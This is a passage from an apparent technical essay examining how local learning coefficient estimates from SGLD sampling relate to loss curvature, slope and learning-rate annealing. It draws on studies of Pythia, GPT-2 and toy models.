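This is good evidence that none of the eight directions is flat on its own, but a combination of them could still be flat. For example, the earlier loss (u + v)² has a fitted power of 2 along u and along v, even though it is flat along u = −v.

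Nadaf also ran SGLD on the KL loss within this subspace, which could in principle detect such a combination because the sampler explores all eight directions together. A minimum with ordinary curvature in all eight directions has a coefficient of 4, but the estimates were 0.00057 for the fine-tuning directions and 0.00006 for the random ones. Nadaf attributes the low values to the localization penalty, which was much stronger than the curvature. Making the checkpoint a minimum removes the slope term but doesn't change how the estimate depends on τ and γ.

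The sampling evidence is weak in other ways too. Nadaf used two chains of 50 steps, and switching to lower numerical precision changed an estimate by a factor of about five. Nadaf treats the coefficient as secondary for these reasons. The study covers one model at one point in training, so it doesn't show how behavioral estimates change over a run.

### The cost of leaving out the data

The LLC matters in Bayesian learning because the free energy formula adds a complexity penalty, λ·log n, to the data-fit term, n·Lₙ(w₀). *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) states the formula for sequence models, with the loss averaged over the true distribution q and w₀ at a local minimum. If the checkpoint's predictions p₀ replace q, the disagreement term in the earlier identity vanishes and the excess loss equals L_KL. Under the usual technical conditions, the formula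 then holds at any checkpoint, but for a different learning problem, in which a Bayesian learner sees real contexts followed by tokens drawn from the checkpoint's predictions. The penalty λ_B·log n in this problem reflects the complexity of the checkpoint's function, including its mistakes.

We cannot use this result to choose between two checkpoints. In the earlier example of two competing minima, the balance between the difference in loss and the difference in LLC determined which minimum the posterior favored. With behavioral losses, each checkpoint has its own loss function, which is zero at that checkpoint, so there is no difference in loss to balance against the difference in LLC. One could add the training loss back and calculate n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ_B·log n, but the free energy theorem does not cover that combination of two losses.

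The model with one weight at 0.7 and a label of 1 illustrates the difficulty. A behavioral loss below 0.01 allows any weight between 0.6 and 0.8, but the training loss falls from 0.16 to 0.04 over that range. After 100 samples, a learner that weights parameters in proportion to exp(−nL) would favor 0.8 over 0.6 by a factor of about 160,000, even though the behavioral loss is the same at both.

Scherlis and Belrose also connect local volume to generalization through data compression. In their argument, a sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with it. The message length needed to specify some network within a neighborhood is roughly minus the logarithm of the neighborhood's volume, and the length needed to encode the data is their total loss, averaged over that neighborhood. Neither quantity requires the checkpoint to be a local minimum, so the calculation also applies on a slope.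 It supports using local volume as a measure of complexity, but gives much less support for using λ_B, because two regions can have the same exponent and very different volumes.

Chen and Murfet propose a definition that still depends on the data. They decompose the distribution of text into patterns, which they call modes, and discard the weakest to obtain an "effective" distribution. Under their assumptions, LLC estimates are insensitive to the discarded modes, which could explain why the estimator works at parameters that do not minimize the full population loss. This explanation requires the checkpoint to be near a minimum of the loss on the effective distribution, which would not be true of a model that is still learning one of the stronger patterns.

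Behavioral loss also does not distinguish useful computation from leftovers of training. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a network trained on modular addition that improves when researchers remove some of its parts. An exact behavioral LLC counts the constraints those parts impose. They would ignore these constraints by using λ_B(ε) at a suitable tolerance ε, and they define the effective parameter count as twice that value. They suggest basing the tolerance on how much models trained from different random seeds vary, but call the choice an open problem.

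Even without such leftovers, λ_B describes how tightly the data inputs constrain the current function, which can differ from the complexity of the solution training is approaching. For example, suppose the model's output is w² and the label is 0. The training loss is then w⁴, which has an LLC of 1/4 at its minimum, w = 0. At any checkpoint w₀ ≠ 0, the behavioral loss is (w² − w₀²)², which has a positive second derivative at w₀, so λ_B is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 however close w₀ is to 0, and is 1/4 only when w₀ = 0.

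An estimate at a finite τ changes more gradually. With τ = 21.7 and weak localization, the behavioral estimate is about 0.51 at w₀ = 1 and 0.24 at w₀ = 0.1. The ordinary estimate is −21.5 at w₀ = 1 and 0.25 at w₀ = 0.1. By w₀ = 0.1, the draws spread several times farther than the remaining distance to the minimum, and at that scale the two losses are almost the same.

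## The view that the estimates measure curvature at a finite scale

The behavioral loss removes the effect of the slope from an estimate. Ji and colleagues found that, close to a trained model, nearly all of what remains is ordinary curvature. Their result supports the view that λ̂ is only a summary of the loss's second derivatives at a scale set by τ and γ. Such a summary exists at any checkpoint, including one that is not a local minimum, but it need not be close to any LLC.

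### A soft count of constrained directions

For a quadratic loss with no slope, write μᵢ for the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The curvature term derived earlier can be rearranged as

λ̂ = ½ · Σ μᵢ / (μᵢ + γ/τ)

A direction with curvature γ/τ contributes 1/4 to the sum. A direction with ten times that curvature contributes 0.45, and one with a tenth of it contributes 0.045. The sum is therefore roughly half the number of directions with curvature above γ/τ, with directions near that threshold counted only in part.

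Without the factor of ½, the soft count is the effective number of well-determined parameters that David MacKay introduced in 1992. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that MacKay's quantity is at most the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The soft count approaches half the rank as γ/τ goes to zero. Like the rank, it does not distinguish quartic directions from unused ones.

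The threshold was about 4.6 in the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues. For their regression transformer, the printed settings imply a τ of 67 or 148, depending on which of two formulas is used, so the threshold was between 0.45 and 1.

If every Hessian eigenvalue is far below the threshold, the sum is approximately τ/(2γ) times the Hessian trace. "Curvature" can therefore mean either the trace or the number of eigenvalues above the threshold. Doubling an eigenvalue that is already large raises the trace a great deal but barely changes the count.

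### The test on Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. They divided it into 144 components, with eight attention heads and one MLP (a feed-forward block that processes each position separately) in each of its 16 layers. The model had to complete strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. With four bracket types, the final model ranked the correct closing bracket first about 60 percent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point.

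The researchers identified the circuit for this task using only interventions and no geometric measurements. They set component outputs to zero, recorded the damage, and assigned roles to 26 components. As a test, they removed from eight early components the 24 dimensions that encode which brackets are still open. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

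To study the geometry, they perturbed one component at a time and measured each displacement in units of the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the weights in the same array at the final checkpoint. The radius r is the standard deviation of the displacement in these units, so γ equals 1/r². They kept only draws that nearly preserved the model's predictions (a KL loss of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points) and moved no array by more than half its RMS size. They evaluated the true KL loss and its quadratic approximation from the Fisher information on the same draws, so any difference between the two estimates comes from higher derivatives.

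For small r, the estimate is

λ̂ ≈ τr²A + τr⁴B

where A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix and B is the average fourth-order term of the loss over random directions. Third-order terms cancel because each displacement is as likely as its opposite. At r = 0.025, the average loss matched the quadratic approximation to within 0.04 percent. The fourth-order share grew to 2.4 percent at r = 0.2 and 9.5 percent at r = 0.4, although at those radii many draws no longer preserved the predictions.

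To cover large τ, the researchers estimated the Fisher eigenvalues of every component at every checkpoint and evaluated the soft count directly. For 33 components, they also measured the correction from higher derivatives. At τr² = 10,000, its median size was 0.032 percent of the count, and it was below 0.33 percent in nine cases out of ten. A quartic direction could affect the estimate only through this correction. At this scale, then, the estimate hardly distinguishes a quartic direction from an unused one, although the LLC is supposed to add that distinction to a count of non-zero eigenvalues.

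The count also never leveled off as τr² increased. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr² up to a million, and by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 over the next two tenfold increases. The eigenvalues have no gap, so lowering the threshold always brings in more directions. If the volume law held at these scales, the estimate would stay near the LLC as τ increased.

Cai reaches a similar position from within singular learning theory, treating the localization radius as a measure of scale rather than a nuisance to eliminate by tuning. In this view, running a longer chain tests whether the estimate is stable at the chosen scale, but the estimate must still be interpreted relative to that scale.

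Some of the agreement with curvature follows from the design, because any smooth loss is nearly quadratic in a small enough region and Ji and colleagues discarded the draws that went further. The size of the correction is still informative, since a head has about two million parameters and small fourth-order terms could have added up across them. These terms could also have canceled, because B averages positive and negative terms. In the first layer's MLP, B was strongly negative at initialization and positive by step 512.

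Results for components may not carry over to the whole model either, because restricting the parameters can create a degeneracy that the full model lacks. Ji and colleagues give the example (y + x²)², which has an LLC of 1/2 when both parameters vary. With y held at zero, it becomes x⁴, which has an LLC of 1/4.

### What the curvature follows during training

If the estimates mostly measure curvature, their value for studying development depends on what curvature correlates with. Ji and colleagues compared A with a component's causal effect, measured by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the component intact and with its output set to zero. They used partial rank correlations, which compare rankings after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

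Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in A and changes in a component's causal effect had a median correlation of 0.51 over the 144 components, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of them. The median correlation between their levels was only 0.15. Much of the 0.51 reflects a trend shared by the whole model, since replacing each component's own causal effect with the median effect of all components gave a correlation of 0.50. Using the effect of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. For 82 percent of components, A correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than it typically did with another component's, so A contains some information specific to each component, but not much.

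The soft count at τr² = 1,000,000 is more specific. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own causal effect and 0.13 with the median effect. However, the first correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it, where the soft count would be most useful.

Ji and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing the number of constraints from their strength. Suppose a component's output is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean sθ, and the checkpoint has θ = 1. The KL loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², whose LLC is 1/2 for every positive s. Setting θ to zero raises the loss by ½s², which can be tiny or enormous depending on s. When a circuit component becomes more important along directions the data already constrain, the trace grows but the number of constraints stays almost the same. Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would therefore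 not reflect this growth.

The gain Fisher, which is the curvature of the KL loss when a component's whole output is scaled up or down, did far better. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect, and controlling for it almost eliminated the association with A. This is less impressive than it sounds, because setting the output to zero is the extreme case of scaling it down. The result mainly shows that small and large changes of scale rank checkpoints similarly.

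A component's curvature can also change because weights elsewhere in the network change. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next, and used them to divide each change in A among the component's own weights, those before it in the network and those after it. Late in training, A rose for most components. Changes in the weights before the component, which determine its input, accounted for the whole rise. Changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered A.

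Finally, trace and count depend on the units of the parameters, whereas the LLC does not change under a smooth change of coordinates. For the first head in the first layer, A fell from 0.167 at initialization to 0.054 at the end when the researchers used the final weights as the unit throughout, but rose from 0.010 to 0.054 when they used the current weights at each checkpoint. Both are correct measurements of the same network, so anyone who reads such a curve as growing or shrinking complexity has to justify the choice of unit.

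### Where ordinary sampling settings take the weights

These results hold near the checkpoint, but the usual sampler does not stay there. Ji and colleagues also ran a conventional sweep of 49,588 SGLD estimates over components, layers and the full model, using the ordinary loss on closing brackets. For the full model they used a step size of 0.000005, γ = 0.1 and τ = 1.77, and averaged over 210 updates.

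With those settings the penalty has almost no effect. On its own it would take 2/(sγ) steps, or 4 million, to shrink a displacement by a factor of e, so over 210 updates it shrinks one by about 0.005 percent. The loss confines the chain only along directions with curvature above roughly 1,100. In other directions the weights diffuse to a standard deviation of √(210 × 0.000005) ≈ 0.032, whereas the nominal γ would eventually allow 3.2. In a flat direction, stopping after 210 updates limits the spread about as much as a γ of 950 would. On a quadratic loss, doubling the number of updates would nearly double the estimate, while doubling γ would leave it unchanged.

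Even this limited diffusion is enough to ruin the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues measured the displacement for five components and the full model at four checkpoints, and the median was 4.8 times the RMS size of the weights. At the final checkpoint, the trained model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38, while the networks sampled around the full model averaged 10.56. A uniform guess over the model's 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.83. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists its own version of this failure, a chain that performs no better than a generic policy, among the pitfalls of tuning the sampler.

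When the sampled networks are this poor, their loss depends little on which checkpoint the chain started from. The estimate is then close to τ·(c − L(w₀)) for some constant c, which is the loss curve turned upside down. Across the 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimates had a correlation of about −0.99 with the checkpoint's loss. The fit was looser after step 2,000, where assuming a constant sampled loss explained 18 percent of the variance in the estimates on one version of the task and 49 percent on the other. A curve of such estimates would plateau wherever the loss does, even if local geometry contributed nothing.

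To check whether the unusually small γ was responsible, Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement with the settings of a widely used software library, γ = 100 and τ = 636, running 160 updates at a step size of 0.00001. The median displacement was still 3.0 times the RMS size, and no chain ended in the region where predictions are preserved. Longer chains would not have helped, because the penalty needs about 2,000 updates to act at this step size, and at equilibrium it would allow a standard deviation of 0.1 in flat directions, compared with the 0.04 that the chains reached.

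With the larger τ, the chains moved downhill instead, and the full model's loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81. Most of the estimates were negative, with a median of −172. This is a clear case of a slope dominating the estimate in a large language model, but Pythia was not trained on these bracket strings, so its loss probably had more room to fall on them than on ordinary text.

To hold the weights within 5 percent of their RMS size, γ would have to be about 700,000. Ji and colleagues say that the loss gradient is then negligible and the sampler draws from the prior, meaning the Gaussian penalty alone. That is true of the positions of the draws, since at τ = 636 only directions with curvature above 1,100 would confine them noticeably. But the average loss over those draws still depends on the Hessian trace and the slope. The behavioral loss has no slope, and one would measure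 A by averaging that loss over draws from the prior. In practice, the difference in loss is small and hard to distinguish from noise, which *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* also lists as a pitfall.

Raising τ along with γ would recover a count, but sampling would then require small steps because of the steepest directions and long chains to explore the rest. Ji and colleagues tried this with a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move. They compared 630 pairs, each consisting of a true loss and a quadratic loss. In 405 pairs, both passed the main convergence check. The failures were concentrated at τ of 100,000 or more and at the largest radius.

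Existing theory of finite chains also covers mainly the tightly localized case. Chen and Murfet prove that if two losses have similar gradients, chains that share the same noise stay close together with high probability, so an estimate cannot resolve small differences between the losses. The theorem requires γ > τM, where M bounds how fast the gradient can change. Since no curvature can exceed M, every direction has curvature below the threshold γ/τ and contributes less than 1/4 in the quadratic model.

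In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, chain length has the most influence on the estimates in flat directions. It does not explain every published estimate, because the regression chains of Hoogland and colleagues ran long enough to settle.

### Information beyond the curvature

The conventional sweep contained information that the local measurements lacked. After controlling for A, the partial correlation between B and a component's SGLD estimate was 0.50, while A had no association with that estimate. Ji and colleagues conclude that a sampler that leaves the neighborhood is affected by how the loss grows beyond its quadratic part.

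Comparing averages over different parts of the chains gives a rough check. For heads and MLPs, estimates from the last 60 of 160 updates were typically 1.89 times those from all 160. If the weights diffuse freely, their squared distance from the checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of updates. A loss that grows with the square of the distance would then give a ratio of about 1.6, and one that grows with the fourth power would give about 2.0. The measured ratio lies between these, closer to the second.

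The SGLD estimates also tracked how well the model represented the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A linear probe could read this distance from the model's activations with increasing accuracy over training. The partial correlation between the estimates and the probe's accuracy was 0.46, much higher than for any local quantity. This is the study's best evidence against a purely local interpretation of the estimates.

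However, this correlation is weak evidence for degeneracy. For changes between neighboring checkpoints it was only 0.02, so the two series share a long-term trend but their short-term changes are nearly uncorrelated. The fourth-order coefficient B also mostly reflects a trend across the whole model, and its association with a component's causal effect is slightly negative. In addition, SGLD adds noise of the same absolute size at every checkpoint, which disturbs small weights more than large ones. Controlling for weight size reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.46.

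### The reply from Hessian statistics

Hoogland and colleagues had already compared their estimates with curvature and found that the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the regression transformer, they tracked the Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue on a batch of 1,024 samples. Both statistics rose with the estimate until about step 20,000, then fell while the estimate kept rising until step 40,000. The curvature and the estimate then fell together until about step 120,000, when the curvature began to rise again while the estimate continued to fall. The Hessian statistics revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

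For that model, this rules out the simplest deflationary account, in which the estimate is proportional to the trace, unless changes in the slope caused every divergence. It does not rule out the soft count. Suppose the threshold is 1, and a checkpoint has one direction of curvature 1,000 and 100 directions of curvature 5. The trace is 1,500 and the soft count is 42. At a later checkpoint, the largest curvature has fallen to 600 and 140 directions have curvature 5. The trace is now 1,300 and the soft count is 59. Both Hessian statistics have fallen while the soft count has risen, as in the second half of stage LR2.

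According to Hoogland and colleagues, the Hessian statistics fail because they depend on the few largest eigenvalues. The soft count does not depend on them in this way, because each direction contributes at most 1/2, however steep it is.

Their most persuasive result is that the estimate fell in stages LR3 and LR4 as parameters stopped affecting the output. A soft count of curvatures would also fall, because those directions lose their curvature. The trace can still rise if the remaining directions become steeper. An exact LLC would fall too, so the decline supports the claim that the estimate responds to unused directions but does not favor the LLC over the soft count.

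### The comparison that would decide

The quadratic prediction for the same checkpoints, at the sampler's own τ and γ, is still missing. The regression transformer has about 50,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes in single precision, which is small enough to compute all its eigenvalues. For the language model, which has 3 million parameters, the approximate method of Ji and colleagues would work, since they applied it to components with more than 33 million. The prediction should use the training loss and include the measured gradient, because the original estimates had a slope term.

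One would then apply the same smoothing and the same rule for stage boundaries to both the quadratic prediction and the difference between the actual estimate and that prediction. If the prediction has the boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000, curvature and slope at a finite scale are enough to explain the stages. If the boundaries appear only in the difference, the estimates contain higher-order information that cannot be computed from the Hessian and gradient.

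There is also a cheaper check that needs no eigenvalues. Multiply τ and γ by the same factor k. The threshold γ/τ stays where it was, so the soft count C does not change. In the quadratic formula the slope term S grows in proportion to k. Ji and colleagues show that the leading correction from higher derivatives, N, shrinks by the same factor at a point with no slope. When the slope is small, the estimate should therefore follow

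λ̂(k) ≈ C − k·S + N/k

Estimates at three values of k, such as 1, 2 and 4, are enough to solve for the three parts at each checkpoint. Dividing the step size by k keeps the number of steps needed to settle the same. The batches would have to be larger, because the injected noise shrinks but the noise from sampling the data does not. The formula also assumes that the draws at k = 1 are close enough for the correction to be small. It would fail at settings like those of the conventional Pythia sweep, and a poor fit at a fourth value of k would reveal the problem.

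## How learning-rate annealing moves the estimates

Most developers lower the learning rate η during a run, so a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in step size as well as in amount of training. A lower rate lets the weights settle closer to the floor of a valley and occupy sharper valleys. Both effects can raise λ̂ while the LLC stays the same. The model also keeps learning, which may change the LLC itself.

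### Settling in a quadratic valley

Take one direction with curvature h and let x be the distance from the minimum. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient hx plus mini-batch noise of variance σ², so each step gives

x ← (1 − ηh)·x − η·noise

If x has variance a, one step turns it into (1 − ηh)²·a + η²σ². The variance stops changing when

a = ησ² / ( h(2 − ηh) )

The average excess loss is ½ha, which is about ησ²/4 when ηh is small. This approximation is proportional to the learning rate η and does not depend on the curvature h, so steep and shallow directions have about the same excess loss.

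A weakly localized estimate is lower than the LLC at the minimum by τ times this excess. With τ = 21.7 and an excess of 0.001, the direction contributes 0.478 on average. If η falls tenfold and the weights have time to settle, the contribution rises to 0.498, although the minimum and its LLC of 1/2 are unchanged. Both values follow from the earlier formula for a noisy checkpoint, λ(1 − τ/T), with T = 2/(ησ²). Over 1,000 such directions, the estimate rises by about 20 while the loss falls by 0.9.

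Stronger localization reduces the effect. Writing e for the excess loss in a direction, the slope term becomes

τe · [ 1 − ( γ/(τh + γ) )² ]

The bracket is always below 1, so settling in a quadratic valley can raise the estimate by at most τ times the loss it removes. If a cooldown (a short final period of annealing) removes 0.1 of loss, the estimate can rise by up to 2.2 at τ = 21.7, by 64 at τ = 636 and by 7,200 at the theoretical value of about 72,000. Settling can't explain a much larger rise unless another part of the loss grew during the cooldown and offset some of the reduction.

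### The river-valley account

Settling is easiest to see in a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps η constant after warmup and lowers it quickly at the end, often over the last 10 percent of steps. The loss stays high during the constant phase and drops sharply during the decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li et al., 2024) explains this with a loss landscape shaped like a river valley, steep across the valley and sloping gently down along the river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides but move quickly downstream. Annealing reduces the bouncing, so the loss falls to reflect the progress made along the river.

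For an idealized landscape, they prove that the distance traveled along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates, while the extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the current rate. The proof assumes a straight river and noise that acts only across it. Their theorem for the constant phase gives the extra loss as ησ²/2 per direction, which is twice the value calculated above. The smaller value is correct for a quadratic loss.

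The larger constant does hold during their decay phase. They chose the schedule that lowers a quadratic loss fastest, with a learning rate of η/(2 + kηh) after k steps of decay. The weights lag behind the falling rate, so their excess loss is always about twice what it would settle to if the rate stopped falling. Reducing the excess tenfold takes 18/(ηh) steps, which is 900 steps in a steep direction where ηh is 0.02 and 180,000 in a shallow one where ηh is 0.0001. A short cooldown therefore removes most of the excess loss in steep directions but very little in shallow ones.

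Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. One run kept η constant for 25 billion tokens. A second branched off at 20 billion tokens and annealed η over the next 5 billion. They measured the loss along the straight line between each run's checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped between the two ends on the constant run, as it would on a line that crosses a valley, but fell smoothly from one end to the other on the annealed branch. This is good evidence of bouncing, although a single line gives little information about the shape of the landscape in other directions.

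In this picture, even a perfectly settled checkpoint is not a local minimum, because the river slopes downhill. For example, in the loss ½hx² − y, the river runs along y, which has no curvature and a slope of 1. At τ = 21.7 and γ = 100, this direction contributes −4.7 to the estimate whatever the value of η. Annealing removes only the part of the gradient that comes from bouncing.

### Smaller steps and sharper curvature

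Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, the edge-of-stability threshold, so cutting η tenfold raises this limit tenfold.

Adam needs a modified limit. It divides the step for weight i by √vᵢ, so the limit applies to the Hessian after dividing each entry (i, j) by the fourth root of vᵢvⱼ. Averaging the gradients over time also changes the constant. If the average gives weight β to its previous value, solving the update on a quadratic loss with vᵢ held fixed gives a limit of

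2(1 + β) / ( (1 − β)·η )

which is 38/η for the usual β of 0.9. The ordinary Hessian therefore has no fixed ceiling under Adam, since weights with larger gradients can tolerate more curvature at the same η.

When the limit rises, curvature can increase but doesn't have to. In the two-weight loss √(1 + x²y²) that Regis and Chewi studied, a run that has settled at a minimum stays there when η falls. Sharpening also requires training to move into steeper regions, which Cohen and colleagues saw happen in their networks.

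When curvature rises, the estimate can rise a great deal. At τ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.089 and a direction of curvature 10 contributes 0.34, though both have an LLC of 1/2. Raising the curvature from 100 to 1,000 increases the contribution only from 0.478 to 0.498. The effect of annealing therefore depends on whether it sharpens the many directions with curvature near the threshold γ/τ, which is about 4.6.

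The sampler's finite-step error also grows with curvature and can exaggerate the change in the estimate. With the settings used by Hoogland and colleagues, this error makes a direction of curvature 50 contribute 0.65 to the estimate. Sampler settings that work before a cooldown may therefore fail after it.

Sharper curvature also makes the gradient a less reliable sign of settling. In a settled quadratic direction, the mean squared gradient is about hησ²/2. If η falls tenfold and h rises tenfold, the gradient stays the same size even though the excess loss is ten times smaller. The growing gradient norms that Defazio measured near the end of training are therefore compatible with settling weights. A better measure of settling is g²/(2h), which is how much the loss could still fall in that direction.

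Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured curvature in a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The Hessian trace stayed steady while the learning rate η was constant and rose abruptly when η decayed. They also estimated the 25 largest eigenvalues. Only the largest of them rose early in the constant phase, but all 25 rose during the decay.

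These measurements support a link between annealing and curvature, but they don't show how much annealing changes λ̂. 25 directions contribute at most 12.5 to the soft count, however steep they become. The trace covers every direction, but a few large eigenvalues can dominate it. The rise in the trace is most relevant to tightly localized or short chains, whose estimates are proportional to the trace when the slope is small.

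### Quantization as a second measure of sharpness

Quantization stores a trained model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each. This changes every weight slightly, and how much the loss increases depends on its curvature. If the rounding errors were random with variance ρ², they would raise the loss by about ½ρ²·tr H on average. Practical methods choose the rounding to limit this increase, so the formula is only a rough guide.

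Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the relative increase in loss from quantizing SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, grew early in training, stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. In the four OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, it rose gradually during a slow cosine decay and steeply during the fast linear decay that followed.

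Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used controlled runs to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of training tokens. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and started separate cooldowns at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. The quantization error was about the same after each cooldown, even though the last branch had trained on several times as much data as the first. Kumar and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that training on more data makes models harder to quantize. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that pattern with cosine schedules, but with a warmup-stable-decay schedule it was weaker at 70 million parameters and absent at 160 million. They conclude that the schedule confounded the earlier result.

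LLC estimates are open to the same confusion, particularly because *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found that they closely follow how much quantization Pythia models tolerate.

Two checkpoints with the same current learning rate η can differ because of the rates that came before. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak gave both lower loss and lower quantization error than a warmup-stable-decay schedule, even though the cosine schedule's rate was lower during the other schedule's decay phase.

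### Learning during a cooldown

A model continues to move along the river while η falls. Decaying η linearly to zero gives half the summed learning rate of holding it constant for the same number of steps, so in the river-valley account the model travels about half as far. What it learns along the way can raise or lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues saw estimates fall when parameters stopped affecting the output.

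A toy language from Wen and colleagues suggests that a cooldown also favors learning the probabilities of uncertain outcomes. Each sentence pairs a city with the name of a resident, and every city has its own distribution of names. At the best parameters, the trace of the Hessian for one city's loss equals 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is the probability of name j. With ten equally likely names, the trace is 0.9. If one name has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine share the rest, it is about 0.02. The loss therefore curves more sharply for cities whose names are hard to predict, so these cities form the steep hillsides, while cities with predictable names form the river.

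A model of either of these two cities alone has an LLC of 4.5, because the data constrain nine independent log-odds in each distribution. But at τ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimates at the minimum would be about 0.096 for the uncertain city and 0.002 for the predictable one.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on such sentences with a constant or a decaying learning rate to see how the schedule affects the two kinds of prediction. The decaying rate helped more for cities with more uncertain names (the rank correlation between improvement and uncertainty was 0.388). For the predictable cities, it gave a slightly higher average loss than the constant rate. A cooldown can therefore change a model's behavior just by improving its probabilities for uncertain tokens. In the toy language, this improvement is the same process as settling, so changed predictions alone do not show that a new circuit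 has formed.

### Pythia as an example

Pythia's public checkpoints are convenient for developmental studies, but its learning-rate schedule makes these effects hard to separate. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) lists the settings for six model sizes between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each run has 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. The learning rate rises for 1,430 steps, then decays along a single cosine to 10 percent of its peak, with no constant phase. Weight decay is 0.1 and does not apply to biases or normalization parameters.

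| Training step | Learning rate, percent of peak |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 40,000 | 85 |
| 71,500 | 56 |
| 100,000 | 29 |
| 120,000 | 16 |
| 143,000 | 10 |

After warmup, the learning rate falls with every step, so no statistical control within a single run can separate its effect on the level of an estimate from the effect of the number of steps. A smooth cosine schedule also has no breakpoint at which to look for a sudden change in the estimate.

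Annealing also weakens weight decay, because each step shrinks a decayed weight by the fraction 0.1·η. For the three smallest models, whose peak rate is 0.001, weight decay acting alone would shrink a weight by a factor of e in 10,000 steps at the peak rate and in 100,000 steps at the final rate. The size of the weights late in the run therefore still reflects earlier, higher learning rates. For weights that feed into a normalization layer, curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their norm, so those earlier rates also affect the curvature.

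Settling alone also does not explain how the training loss changed. Wang and colleagues report that the smoothed loss of the 70-million-parameter model reached its minimum near step 50,000 and then rose while η kept falling. The 160-million model's loss reached its minimum near step 76,000, while the 410-million model's loss was still falling slightly at the end. Settling by itself would lower the loss, so something else must have outweighed it in the two smaller models. For those models, the limit of τ times the fall in loss would be misleading, because the total loss does not show how much settling took place.

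Some evidence suggests that Pythia's weights bounce. Wang and colleagues compared the direction in which each weight moved over 1,000 steps with its direction over the next 5,000. A random walk would keep the same direction half the time, and a weight that jumps independently around a fixed value would do so a third of the time. In the large weight matrices of the 70-million-parameter model, the typical share of weights that kept their direction fell to about 43 percent at step 98,000, so the weights partly reversed their earlier movement. In the 160-million and 410-million models, this share rose later in the run. The rise is ambiguous because a lower learning rate both shrinks the bounce and slows each weight's return.

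In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the Fisher trace of every component fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, before rising again late. Increased sharpness from annealing could explain the late rise but not the long fall before it. The late rise came from weights earlier in the network, but annealing could still be the cause because the lower learning rate applies to those weights too. Ji and colleagues control for the training step but not the learning rate, and Wang and colleagues do not list the 1B model's schedule.

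Wang and colleagues also report that the public 1B checkpoint for step 116,000 is defective and appears to come from a different run. One bad checkpoint among the 154 would barely affect a rank correlation over the whole run, but any sudden jump in the estimates at that step would not reflect training.

### Branching from one checkpoint

None of the studies cited here reports LLC estimates from the same run before and after a cooldown, which would be the most direct evidence. Lau and colleagues obtained lower estimates from image classifiers trained at higher learning rates, the direction that both settling and curvature predict. But these were separate runs, which may have ended in different parts of the loss landscape.

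A better experiment would train two branches from one checkpoint on the same batches in the same order, keeping η constant in one and annealing it in the other. The GPT-2 runs of Wen and colleagues already have this form, separating at 20 billion tokens and ending at 25 billion. Since both branches see the same data, a difference between their final estimates that exceeds the sampling error must come from the learning rate. However, the branches will not have traveled equally far along the river. With a linear decay to zero, the constant branch most closely matches the annealed branch's final distance at its halfway point, 22.5 billion tokens.

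Raising η again would help identify what changed. Wen and colleagues propose a schedule that returns directly from an annealed checkpoint to the high constant rate, and models trained this way reached losses within 0.006 of those of separately trained cosine runs. If an increase in the estimate disappears soon after η returns to its old value, it probably came from settling or sharper curvature, whereas an increase from new structure should remain. Estimating with the behavioral loss then helps tell settling from curvature, because that loss has no slope at the checkpoint.

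| Effect of annealing | Estimate with the training loss | Estimate with the behavioral loss | After η returns to its old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights settle | Rises by at most τ times the loss removed | Nearly unchanged | Falls back |
| Curvature sharpens | Rises | Rises | Falls back if the curvature exceeds the restored limit |
| Model learns new structure | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Change remains |

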